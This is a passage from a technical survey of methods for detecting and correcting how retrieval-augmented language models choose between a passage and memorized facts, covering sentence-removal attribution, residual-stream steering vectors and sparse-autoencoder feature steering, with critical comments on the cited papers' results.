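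A single head or layer may also mix several functions. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore builds a detector, RAGLens, from the features of a sparse autoencoder. The method selects the features that are most informative about whether a response is faithful, then adds up a separate contribution from each to get a score. A user can see which features raised the score, which is harder with a probe on thousands of unnamed activations. The paper reports features that are active specifically during RAG hallucinations, but this doesn't show that they cause the errors.

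### Removing the sentence an answer depended on

A more direct test of whether a model used a sentence is to take the sentence away. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, do this with a method called ARC-JSD. The model first answers the question $Q$ with the full context $C$. The researchers then remove one sentence $c_i$ at a time, keep the answer fixed, and measure how much the predicted distribution changes at each token $r_j$ of the answer:

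$$\mathrm{score}(c_i) = \sum_{j} \mathrm{JSD}\big(P(r_j \mid C, Q),\; P(r_j \mid C \setminus c_i, Q)\big)$$

The sentence with the highest score is the one the answer depended on most. When Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct answered a question about who founded the Burntisland Shipbuilding Company, the highest-scoring sentence was the one naming the brothers Amos and Wilfrid Ayre. Pieces of their names contributed most to its score.

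On MuSiQue, where prompts average 94 sentences, the method found the annotated supporting sentence about 10.7 per cent more accurately than the alternatives, averaged over four models. It needs no training, but it takes one additional run of the model for every sentence. Attention-based detectors need no additional runs, so they are better suited to checking an answer while the model is writing it.

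If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, the researchers recommend reporting that the model used no evidence from the passage. This could warn a user that an answer came from memory, but scores can also be low for other reasons. If two sentences both state that Warsaw is the capital, removing either one leaves the other, so neither will score highly even if the model relied on them. The score can also be low when the model has memorized the fact, because a model that took Warsaw from the passage may still answer Warsaw from memory after the sentence is removed.

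A high score is easier to interpret because it shows that the output depended on the sentence. But the model may still have misread the sentence, as in the profit and revenue example, so a correct attribution does not guarantee a faithful answer.

The same measure can identify heads and feed-forward layers whose output changes when the most important sentence is removed. In a test on 200 HotpotQA questions, the researchers scaled down the top five of these heads and layers in Qwen2-7B-Instruct when they did not move the prediction towards the response. The share of answers that contradicted the correct answer in the context fell from 13.4 to 8.2 per cent, a difference of about ten answers, with almost no change in F1 score. Scaling random components lowered the share only to 12.7 per cent and reduced the F1 score from 76.1 to 69.4.

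## Steering with a single direction in the residual stream

Once a detector flags a phrase that departs from the passage, the system needs a way to correct it. Most corrections change the output of particular heads, neurons or layers. Activation steering instead adds one vector to the residual stream, usually at a single layer. If one direction controls whether the model answers London or Warsaw, a developer could push the model towards the passage or towards its memorized facts by changing only the vector's scale.

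### Building the vector and adding it

To build a steering vector, a researcher runs the model on two groups of prompts, such as questions with a passage and the same questions without one. For each prompt, the researcher records the residual stream at the last position of one layer. The difference-in-means vector is the average of one group minus the average of the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\text{context}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\text{memory}}$$

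Alexander Turner and colleagues built such vectors from a single pair of opposite prompts, and Nina Panickssery and colleagues made the method more robust by averaging over many pairs. During generation, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the current state $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here is an invented example in which the residual stream has only two entries:

| Group | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
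|---|---|---|---|
| Context | (3, 2) | (1, 4) | (2, 3) |
| Memory | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

The steering vector is (2, 3) − (1, 1) = (1, 2). Suppose the state on the Poland prompt is (2, 0), and London's logit minus Warsaw's equals the second entry minus half of the first. The logit difference is then −1, so Warsaw is about 2.7 times as probable as London. With $\alpha = 1$, the state becomes (3, 2) and the difference rises to 0.5, so London is about 1.6 times as probable as Warsaw. With $\alpha = 2$, the state is (4, 4) and London is about 7.4 times as probable. A negative $\alpha$ makes Warsaw more probable than it was without steering.

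In a real model, later layers process the edited state, so the effect is not proportional to $\alpha$. Averaging also keeps every systematic difference between the two groups, so if all the context prompts are longer, the vector will include a signal for length.

### An instruction that names the source

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), Minder, Du and colleagues gave the model the same passage and question twice, changing only an instruction. One instruction was to ignore the context, and the other was to use only the context. They scored models by pair accuracy, which counts an item as correct only if the model gives the right answer under both instructions, so a model that always answers from the passage scores zero.

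Most of their analysis used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on 2,048 examples from BaseFakepedia, a dataset of generated paragraphs with false answers to questions about 23 relations. The fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of about 90 per cent.

To find where the instruction takes effect, the researchers patched the attention outputs at the last position from one version of the prompt into the other. A model with 32 layers has $2^{32}$ possible sets of layers to patch, too many to test individually, so their algorithm first searches for a range of consecutive layers that makes the other version's answer readable. It then adds later layers that would otherwise suppress this answer. The number of runs it needs grows linearly with the number of layers.

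Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in both directions. When the researchers switched the model towards the context, the context answer stayed improbable until after layer 24, so the earlier layers probably carry the choice of source and not the answer itself. In separate tests, neither answer could change without layer 24. Minder and colleagues hypothesize that this layer reads the choice and loads the matching answer.

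They then looked for a one-dimensional subspace at layer 16 that encodes the choice. A unit vector $u$ defines this subspace, and the state's value along it is $u \cdot h$. Training adjusted $u$ until copying this one value between the two versions of the prompt also switched the answer, while the model's own weights stayed fixed. The researchers could then delete the instruction from the prompt and set the value directly:

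$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

The values $c = 6$ for the context and $c = -6$ for memory were chosen on a validation set. Setting the value to 6 moves a state at −2 by 8 but a state at 5 by only 1, whereas adding $\alpha v$ would move both by the same amount.

With this edit and no instruction, the fine-tuned model had a pair accuracy of 83 per cent, compared with 95 per cent when it received the instruction. The same $u$ also raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without this fine-tuning to 73 per cent, well above its score with written instructions, so the fine-tuning probably did not create the direction. The base model scored zero without examples, which Minder and colleagues attribute to its lack of training in following instructions. With ten examples in the prompt, the base model did better than the steered fine-tuned model. The researchers also found a subspace of this kind in Gemma-2-9B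 and Mistral-7B.

Across versions of Llama, pair accuracy correlated strongly (0.908) with the gap between the average values of $u \cdot h$ under the two instructions. This suggests that versions that perform well on the task also separate the two instructions clearly along $u$.

The edit works best when the model can copy the answer from the context. In an arithmetic test, a passage might falsely state that (5 + 1)/2 is 7, or only that 5 + 1 is 8, so that the model has to halve 8 to get 4. Models were better at giving the context's answer when the passage stated it directly. Many questions about retrieved documents need a step of reasoning, so this is a serious limitation for RAG.

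### ContextFocus

Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFocus*, built a steering vector by contrasting prompts that contain an instruction, a passage and a question with prompts that contain only the question. They averaged over 1,501 NQ-Swap items and drew the instruction at random from 20 rewordings so that the vector would not depend on one phrase. They then tested the vector at every layer with $\alpha = 2$ on 200 other questions and kept the layer that gave the most context answers, which was layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 11 in Mistral-7B and layer 32 in Llama-3.1-70B. They added the vector at every token the model generated.

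The main test used ConFiQA, whose passages are false. The standard prompt already tells the model to answer from the context. A stronger one presents the passage as something Bob said and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The table gives the percentage of context answers from the instruction-tuned models:

| Model and question set | Standard prompt | Opinion prompt | Steering | Steering and opinion prompt |
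|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, single fact | 35.3 | 70.4 | 70.9 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chain with one false fact | 30.2 | 36.9 | 54.5 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chain of false facts | 12.5 | 30.0 | 53.3 | 48.6 |
| Mistral-7B, single fact | 58.9 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 75.1 |
| Mistral-7B, chain with one false fact | 29.3 | 42.0 | 40.5 | 51.4 |
| Mistral-7B, chain of false facts | 19.7 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 50.6 |
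| Llama-3.1-70B, single fact | 47.3 | 64.0 | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chain with one false fact | 37.1 | 52.1 | 47.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chain of false facts | 28.8 | 50.6 | 40.9 | 53.4 |

Steering always improved on the standard prompt, and adding steering to the opinion prompt always helped. But the opinion prompt alone worked better than steering alone on the chained questions in Mistral and the larger Llama. In the smaller Llama, adding the opinion prompt to steering reduced context answers on both sets of chained questions. The share of memory answers hardly changed, so most of the answers that replaced the context answers seem to have matched neither the context nor memory.

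The method from *Context-DPO*, which further trains a model to prefer answers that follow the context, produced more such answers than ContextFocus in all six comparisons with the opinion prompt. With the standard prompt, ContextFocus produced more in three of the six. Building the steering vector takes far less computation than this training, and a vector built from 1,500 ConFiQA examples was almost identical to one built from 13,500.

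The choice of examples mattered more than their number. The ConFiQA vectors raised the share of answers that Llama-3.1-8B took from the context to only about 55, 44 and 26 per cent on the three sets, well below the results for the NQ-Swap vector. The paper doesn't explain this gap.

Sample outputs suggest that some unsteered errors occurred because the model rejected the passage's claim, not because it failed to process it. When a passage claimed that France's official language is Irish, Llama-3.1-8B replied that it is French, not Irish. With steering, it answered Irish.

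Anand and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ for Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 single-fact questions. The table gives percentages, and "repetitive" means that the output visibly loops:

| $\alpha$ | Context answers | Memory answers | Memorization ratio | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1 | 30.4 | 45.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 60.3 | 17.7 | 22.7 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 57.3 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
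| 4 | 24.3 | 5.0 | 17.1 | 52.9 |

The memorization ratio is lowest at $\alpha = 3$, although the model follows the context much less often there than at $\alpha = 2$. The best strength also varies by question, and Anand and colleagues suggest adapting it to each input.

### Choosing a layer by angle

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, left out the instruction. Their clean prompt was a question alone, and their conflict prompt put a false passage before the question. They kept questions that the model answered correctly in five different wordings but for which it gave the passage's false answer on the conflict prompt. Their vector is the clean average minus the conflict average, so a positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards memory and a negative one pushes it towards the context. They added the vector only at the last position of the prompt.

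Lou and colleagues choose the layer where the two averages have the lowest cosine similarity, meaning they point in the most different directions. For example, averages of (1, 1) and (2, 3) have a similarity of 0.98, while averages of (3, −1) and (2, 3) have a similarity of 0.26, so they would choose the layer with the second pair. They exclude the final layer because the angle there may just reflect the answer the model is about to give. They selected layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and layer 21 in Qwen3-8B.

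The rule removes the need to search over layers. When the researchers ran that search as a check, layers with a wide angle generally gave the strongest steering. The exact position of the edit within a layer still matters. Adding the vector between the attention heads and the feed-forward block, instead of after both, raised the share of answers that followed the context on NQ-Swap from 60.2 to 71.1 per cent in Mistral and from 55.5 to 59.7 per cent in Llama. In Gemma, the same change lowered it from 65.4 to 53.2 per cent.

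### Comparison with eight other methods

Lou and colleagues compared their vector with the learned subspace of Minder and colleagues and with ContextFocus, PH3, JUICE, IRCAN and three other methods. Of these three, CSKS steers a model using proxy models, CK-PLUG changes token probabilities during decoding, and SpARE, from Zhao and colleagues, edits sparse-autoencoder features. Lou and colleagues counted a response towards a source only if it contained that source's answer and not the other's.

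This table gives context answers on NQ-Swap, in per cent, for all of these methods except IRCAN:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.4 | 36.7 | 52.6 | 45.8 |
| ContextFocus | 56.8 | 42.3 | 58.1 | 51.2 |
| Learned subspace | 52.3 | 46.1 | 60.7 | 54.6 |
| CSKS | 57.2 | 49.7 | 62.9 | 56.8 |
| CK-PLUG | 53.4 | 55.2 | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| PH3 | 52.4 | 51.5 | 54.3 | 49.1 |
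| JUICE | 54.5 | 48.4 | 66.9 | 58.3 |
| SpARE | 52.7 | 54.4 | 68.3 | 55.9 |
| Lou and colleagues' vector | 55.5 | 56.0 | 65.4 | 60.2 |

The vector scores highest here for Qwen and Mistral, but not for Llama or Gemma. The paper prints Llama's 55.5 in bold as the best result, although CSKS and ContextFocus both scored higher. It also swaps two attributions, crediting PH3 to Li and colleagues and JUICE to Jin and colleagues.

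Pushing towards memory had a larger effect than pushing towards the context in every model except Qwen. On NQ-Swap, the vector raised the share of memory answers from 32.8 to 80.9 per cent in Gemma and from 33.7 to 56.8 per cent in Llama. It beat all eight alternatives in every model except Llama, where SpARE reached 58.7 per cent.

The ranking depends partly on the test set-up. ContextFocus gained 7.4 points for Llama in this comparison, but Anand and colleagues found that it raised the share of the same model's answers that followed the context on NQ-Swap from 55.5 to 75.4 per cent. They told the model to answer from the context and did not restrict the test to questions it could answer from memory. Either difference could make it easier to push the model towards the context.

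Lou and colleagues also increased the number of passages supporting the false answer. The results for Llama, in per cent, were:

| Passages | Context answers, no steering | Context answers, steered to context | Memory answers, no steering | Memory answers, steered to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.4 | 55.5 | 33.7 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 54.2 | 58.1 | 30.5 | 55.2 |
| 4 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 25.4 | 53.6 |
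| 8 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 17.1 | 47.9 |

With eight passages, steering towards the context increases the share of answers that follow it by only 1.3 points. The extra passages alone increased that share by 24 points, so a RAG system that retrieves several documents that agree has little to gain from the vector. Steering towards memory still has a strong effect and could help when several planted documents repeat the same false claim.

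The breakdown by difficulty is inconsistent with the overall figure of 55.5 per cent. Lou and colleagues report that steering towards the context gave 56.2 per cent context answers on easy questions, 57.3 per cent on medium ones and 74.3 per cent on hard ones. The overall figure is lower than all three, which is impossible if the groups together make up the same test set.

### Transfer to documents, conversations and rules

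Lou and colleagues tested how well the vector generalizes by applying the version from NQ-Swap to other datasets. In Llama, the share of context answers rose from 30.0 to 53.3 per cent on MemoTrap and from 27.0 to 34.1 per cent on MacNoise, but only from 60.0 to 60.7 per cent on CounterFact. In Gemma, the gain was larger on CounterFact (25 points) than on MemoTrap (4 points).

The researchers then tried tasks that resemble real applications. RGB consists of 100 questions with deliberately false passages, and CRAG uses search results that may be noisy or out of date. LoCoMo, LoCoMo-Plus and LongMemEval ask about earlier parts of long conversations. IFEval and FollowBench check whether a response obeys rules about its format, length or content. The scores before and after steering were:

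| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 62.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 81.0 → 86.0 |
| CRAG | 23.7 → 25.8 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 27.3 → 28.5 |
| LoCoMo | 8.5 → 13.2 | 9.8 → 13.1 | 8.8 → 10.5 | 9.4 → 10.7 |
| LoCoMo-Plus | 32.7 → 36.7 | 28.2 → 45.4 | 9.2 → 17.2 | 32.7 → 35.9 |
| LongMemEval | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 | 42.0 → 44.2 | 40.2 → 41.6 |
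| IFEval | 33.6 → 35.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 | 29.2 → 30.5 | 25.1 → 29.4 |
| FollowBench | 14.5 → 14.9 | 15.7 → 18.3 | 16.1 → 17.0 | 14.9 → 15.9 |

Every score went up, which is unusual for an edit that uses no data from the new tasks. Most of the gains on RGB are large, and it is the only one of these tasks designed to conflict with what the model has memorized. A model scores on RGB by giving the false answer, for example that Germany won the 2018 World Cup final. Outside RGB, the gains range from 0.4 to 4.7 points, except for two larger ones on LoCoMo-Plus. Llama's 1.4-point gain on IFEval amounts to seven prompts out of 500.

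Lou and colleagues acknowledge that outside RGB, a correct answer from the steered model doesn't show why the unsteered model failed. A model that fails to recall a detail from an earlier conversation may have no competing fact in memory. The vector could be helping it find the detail or follow the question more closely.

The control vector, built from a random split of the prompts, barely changed the scores. This is a weak control because the averages of two random groups are nearly equal, so the vector between them is probably very short. A random direction of the same length as the real vector would be a stricter test.

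Other details make the size of the effect uncertain. The appendix lists examples in which a positive $\alpha$ moved the model to the false answer in the passage, such as Germany for the World Cup, although the method defines positive values as pushing towards memory. It also reports how many of Llama's outputs were valid at each strength. On MacNoise, valid outputs fell from 1,047 without steering to 706 at the strength chosen for steering towards the context, while the rate of context answers rose from 27.3 to 43.8 per cent. If the rate is a share of valid outputs, the number of context answers grew only from about 286 to 309. On ParaConflict, the rate rose from 81.8 to 98.8 per cent, but the number of context answers would have fallen from about 1,400 to 1,276.

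### Conflicts in code

Programming libraries change after a model's training ends, so a coding assistant often has to follow documentation that contradicts what it has memorized. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) simulated this with three Llama 3 models. They had a model solve a Python problem, picked a function or operator it had used, and asked again with a claim that Python had removed it or that a new function had replaced it. When the claim mentioned only a removal, they counted code without the removed function or operator as following the context.

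They also used questions about world capitals and Olympic gold medallists. Their steering vector is the difference in means between conflict prompts and ordinary prompts, projected onto the direction of a probe that predicts the source of the answer. If $\theta$ is the probe's weight vector with a length of 1, and $\bar{h}_1$ and $\bar{h}_0$ are the two averages, the vector is

$$s = \big((\bar{h}_1 - \bar{h}_0) \cdot \theta\big)\,\theta$$

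The projection discards any difference between the groups that the probe doesn't use. The success rate is the share of prompts that switched to the intended source, among those that did not already follow it. The table gives this rate in per cent, first towards memory and then towards the context:

| Task | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 6.4 / 2.4 | 21.4 / 23.7 | 20.0 / 1.0 |
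| Olympic medallists | 0.0 / none left to switch | 1.0 / 20.0 | 3.8 / 24.0 |
| Code, HumanEval+ | 31.3 / 16.3 | 31.8 / 17.1 | 26.1 / 10.5 |
| Code, MBPP+ | 0.0 / 23.9 | 41.2 / 6.0 | 20.0 / 5.7 |
| Code, vector from the questions | 4.4 / 2.3 | 10.0 / 1.2 | 25.0 / 9.2 |

On code, steering towards memory usually worked better than steering towards the context, although a developer with new documentation would need the model to follow the context. On Olympic medallists, the 3B and 8B models were easier to steer towards the context. Bae and colleagues suggest that models hold facts about capitals and Python more firmly than facts about past Olympic winners.

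Some of these rates are based on very few prompts. Each experiment used 100 prompts, but the 8B model already answered nearly all the questions about capitals from memory, so its 20 per cent success rate towards memory is probably one prompt out of about five. A switch towards the context may also be less useful than it seems, because code that no longer contains the removed function counts as a success even if it is broken.

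The last row shows whether a vector from questions about capitals and medallists also works on code. In the 8B model, it switched 12.6 per cent of cases overall. The abstract calls this an improvement of up to 12.6 per cent over a random baseline, but the results table gives 12.6 per cent as the success rate and contains no baseline. Most of the researchers' probes trained on questions were near chance on code, although one in the 8B model reached 80.65 per cent.

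### A choice of source or sensitivity to any text

A vector that separates prompts with a passage from prompts without one might encode a choice between two sources. It might also encode only that there is text to draw on. To distinguish these explanations, Lou and colleagues built two further vectors, replacing the false passage with one that supports the true answer or with an irrelevant one from another question. The table gives the percentage of answers from the intended source:

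| Dataset and intended source | No steering | Conflicting passage | Supporting passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict, memory | 15.9 | 86.5 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| MacNoise, memory | 46.2 | 73.5 | 67.1 | 62.1 |
| MemoTrap, memory | 67.1 | 84.1 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| CounterFact, memory | 36.0 | 54.4 | 46.1 | 49.1 |
| ParaConflict, context | 81.7 | 96.5 | 84.4 | 83.2 |
| MacNoise, context | 27.4 | 44.5 | 31.2 | 34.0 |
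| MemoTrap, context | 29.7 | 57.0 | 49.9 | 47.5 |
| CounterFact, context | 60.8 | 64.1 | 57.6 | 55.1 |

The vector from conflicting passages always worked best, and Lou and colleagues conclude that it captures more than general sensitivity to context. But when they steered the model towards memory, the vector from irrelevant passages produced about half to four fifths as much gain. This part of the effect doesn't require a mechanism for choosing a source, because removing the signal that a passage is present could make the model answer as if it had seen only the question.

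The conflict matters more when steering towards the context. The vectors from supporting and irrelevant passages had small effects on ParaConflict and MacNoise and reduced context answers on CounterFact. They produced most of the gain only on MemoTrap.

The three vectors have cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90, so they point in much the same direction. Subtracting the average for conflicting passages from the average for supporting ones would remove much of what they share. The appendix defines such a difference vector, but the comparison above doesn't include it.

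Steering also changes answers when the prompt contains no passage to compete with memory. On questions that Llama had answered perfectly without a passage, steering it towards memory lowered accuracy to between 80.8 and 98.0 per cent, depending on the dataset. A vector that only selected memory over context should not have changed these answers.

Varying the instruction gives a cleaner contrast, because the passage can stay the same. Anand and colleagues separated the two parts of their vector on NQ-Swap, where Llama-3.1-8B answered from the context 55.5 per cent of the time without steering. The vector from adding only the passage raised this to 67.0 per cent, the vector from adding only the instruction raised it to 64.0, and the full vector raised it to 75.4. The presence of a passage can't explain the gain from the instruction or the results of Minder and colleagues, who also kept the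 passage fixed.

These vectors may instead carry a more general tendency to follow instructions. The small gains on IFEval would fit this explanation, and Minder and colleagues leave open whether their subspace affects instruction-following generally. They learned their direction at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, while Anand and colleagues used layer 13 and Lou and colleagues used layer 10. All three edits change the answer, but they may not act on the same direction. Researchers could test this by building all three vectors at one layer, removing from each the part it shares with the others, and checking whether each still has its effect.

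## Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

A steering vector built from averages can also pick up irrelevant differences between prompts, such as length. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the residual stream into separate features, so a researcher might make a cleaner edit by changing only those tied to answering London or Warsaw.

### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE's encoder turns the residual stream $h$ into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ from them:

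$$z = \sigma\big(W(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i f_i$$

Here $\sigma$ sets negative or small entries to zero, and $f_i$ is the vector for feature $i$. Training adjusts the weights $W$, the feature vectors and the constant terms $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$, typically to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes feature activity, so only a few features are active at once. For Llama-3-8B, the encoder expands the 4,096 entries of an activation vector into 131,072 features. Ideally, each feature tracks one property of the text, so a researcher could leave out a feature for length and keep one for the choice of source.

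A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the residual stream is never exact. When Zhao and colleagues edited the feature activations and passed the reconstruction on to later layers, accuracy fell almost to zero. Their method, SpARE, therefore keeps the original residual stream and adds only the change produced by the edit.

### How SpARE selects and edits features

Zhao and colleagues ran each model on conflict prompts and divided these by whether the model answered from context ($C$) or memory ($M$). They encoded the residual stream at the last position and calculated the mutual information between each feature's activation $Z_i$ and the source of the answer $Y$:

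$$I(Z_i; Y) = \sum_{z} \sum_{y \in \{C, M\}} P(z, y) \log_2 \frac{P(z, y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}$$

If the two groups are the same size, a feature that is active on every context answer and no memory answer has 1 bit of mutual information. A feature that is active equally often in both groups has zero. In each layer, SpARE selects features in descending order of mutual information until they account for a set share of the total, between 1 and 7 per cent depending on the model. A feature counts as a context feature if its average activation is higher for context answers, and otherwise as a memory feature.

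To push a model towards memory, SpARE removes context features and adds memory features in one step. If $z_{C,i}$ is the average activation of a context feature on context answers and $z_{M,i}$ that of a memory feature on memory answers (each is zero for all other features), the edit is

$$z_i^- = \min(z_i, z_{C,i}), \qquad z_i^+ = \max(z_{M,i} - z_i, 0)$$

$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_i (z_i^+ - z_i^-)\, f_i$$

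With four invented features, the calculation looks like this:

| Feature | Current activation | Average for its source | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, context | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2, context | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3, memory | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4, not selected | 4.0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The limits prevent the edit from removing more of a feature than is present, but only before the researchers multiply the whole change by an $\alpha$ of 1.8 to 3. With $\alpha = 2$, the edit subtracts 4.0 units of feature 1, which has an activation of only 3.0. Swapping the roles of the two groups pushes the model towards the context.

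SpARE edits layers 13 to 16 in Llama-3-8B, 12 to 15 in Llama-2-7B, and 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 in Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma it changes fewer than 400 features, which is less than 0.05 per cent of the features in those layers. It needs activations from at least 128 examples to work well. It also needs an SAE for every edited layer. No public SAEs existed for Llama-2-7B, so Zhao and colleagues trained their own, which took about 300 GPU hours per layer.

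### SpARE's gains

Zhao and colleagues report gains of about 10 per cent over other activation edits and 15 per cent over contrastive decoding methods such as context-aware decoding (CAD). The table averages their exact-match scores over the three models and two datasets, NQ-Swap and MacNoise:

| Method | Memory answers when pushing towards memory | Context answers when pushing towards context |
|---|---|---|
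| No steering | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Best other activation edit in each test | 30.4 | 67.2 |
| CAD | 33.1 | 66.1 |
| Examples in the prompt | 33.5 | 58.9 |
| SpARE | 39.5 | 81.4 |

SpARE leads CAD by 15 points when steering models towards the context, but by only about 6 points when steering them towards memorized facts. Putting three worked examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt did nearly as well as SpARE on NQ-Swap, where models answered from the context 69.0 per cent of the time, against 73.6 per cent with SpARE. On MacNoise, however, the examples made models follow the context less often than with no intervention.

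Removing either the context features or the memory features without adding the other set made the models give neither expected answer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as successful removal of the original behaviour, but it could equally mean that the edit pushed the residual stream into a state that later layers can't process. Adding features without removing any did worse than no steering.

These results don't settle whether steering with the dictionary works better than steering with a dense vector. In the comparison by Lou and colleagues, SpARE gave the most context answers in Gemma but fewer than ContextFocus's dense vector in Llama. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, also found mixed results on conflict prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, a difference-in-means vector succeeded in 60.3 per cent of cases and SpARE in 59.8 per cent.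 In Llama-2-7B, SpARE succeeded in 69.7 per cent and the difference-in-means vector in 63.6 per cent.

Liu and colleagues suspect that SpARE and similar methods choose the wrong features. They kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100 features. A few sets would probably do better by chance, so this is modest evidence against the ranking. They attribute the problem to SAEs often splitting one concept into several similar features, only some of which score highly. Including features whose vectors point in similar directions to the top ones raised SpARE's success rate by 1.6 points in Llama-2-7B and 0.3 in Gemma-2-2B.

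### Paths of features across layers

A feature may also score highly only because another feature activates it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* by steering one feature at a time in Gemma-2-9B. In layers 30 and 31, some single features corrected more memory answers than SpARE's full set for that layer, and the most useful feature in layer 30 had fairly low mutual information. But the comparison also varied the strength of the edit, because they pushed single features to twice their largest recorded activation, whereas SpARE's edit depends on average activations.

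Their method, key path identification, looks for features that many others activate:

1. In each of a range of layers, take the ten context features with the highest mutual information.
2. Strengthen each feature alone on ten prompts, and record the five features in the same layer and in each later layer whose activations rise most. Draw an arrow from the strengthened feature to each of these.
3. Rank the features by the number of arrows that point to them (their in-degree).
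4. Steer the top-ranked features one at a time on 200 prompts. The layer with the most effective feature becomes the key layer.
5. Steer the top-ranked features in the key layer and the layers before it together.

A "key path" is a set of 8 to 15 features in neighbouring layers, such as layers 24 to 28 of Gemma, in which earlier features tend to activate later ones. An arrow from one feature to another shows that strengthening the first increases the activation of the second, but not that the first changes the answer through the second.

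Zhang and colleagues tested the method on prompts for which a model had given the memorized answer despite an altered passage. The table shows the percentage that switched to the passage's answer:

| Model and dataset | SpARE | Key path |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap | 68.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, NQ-Swap | 69.5 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, MacNoise | 55.7 | 63.8 |
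| Llama-3.1-8B, MacNoise | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MacNoise | 43.0 | 75.8 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 18 per cent over SpARE's scores, or about 10 percentage points. More than half of this gain comes from Gemma on MacNoise. Without that case, the average gain is 5.6 points. The choice of layers may explain much of the Gemma result, because the key layer was 28 and SpARE ran with its original settings, which skip layers 26 to 28.

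The smaller edit did less damage to accuracy on other questions. On questions with unaltered passages that the models had already answered correctly, accuracy stayed between 95.0 and 99.2 per cent with key paths, compared with 76.8 to 95.3 per cent with SpARE. The difference was larger on FaithEval's counterfactual passages, which neither method had used to select features. Unsteered models scored 48 to 52 per cent on these passages. Key paths raised accuracy to between 58 and 61 per cent, while SpARE lowered it to between 11 and 22 per cent in the two Llama models.

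Key paths only add features, which Zhang and colleagues found easier to control than removing them. Zhao and colleagues had found that adding features alone failed, possibly because of which features they added. The strongest features in key paths made later attention heads attend more to the answer in the passage, so this edit may work partly in the same way as changing attention directly.

### Features that respond and features that act

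Researchers disagree about whether SAE features are good units for changing a model. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested whether four SAEs separate knowledge of a city's country from knowledge of its continent. They patched selected features from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Toronto. If an SAE separates the two, patching the "country" features should change the model's answer from Canada to Japan but leave the continent as North America.

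For comparison, they used individual neurons and distributed alignment search, a supervised method that learns directions for this task, much as Minder and colleagues learned their subspace. At layers 1 and 5, the supervised method scored 94 to 96 per cent, neurons scored 71 to 73, the best SAE scored 70 to 73 and the other three SAEs scored 39 to 64. The two facts are separable, but the SAEs did not separate them better than neurons did. Part of the problem was poor reconstruction. At layer 1, replacing the residual stream with its SAE reconstruction, without patching anything, preserved at most 67 per cent of the facts for three of the SAEs. The test covered only 40 cities and one small, old model.

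A second negative result came from AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in 2025. It tests whether a steered model can work a concept into its answer while staying fluent and following the instruction, and scores each answer from 0 to 2. SAE features did worse than simple baselines. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the benchmark used the wrong features. Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it. Such an "input feature" may have little effect on what the model writes, whereas an "output feature" raises the probability of a recognizable set of words.

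To find output features, Arad and colleagues apply the logit lens to a feature's vector, which gives the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. They then amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the highest-ranked of those tokens. If its rank is $r$, its probability $p$ and the vocabulary size $|V|$, the output score is the change in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

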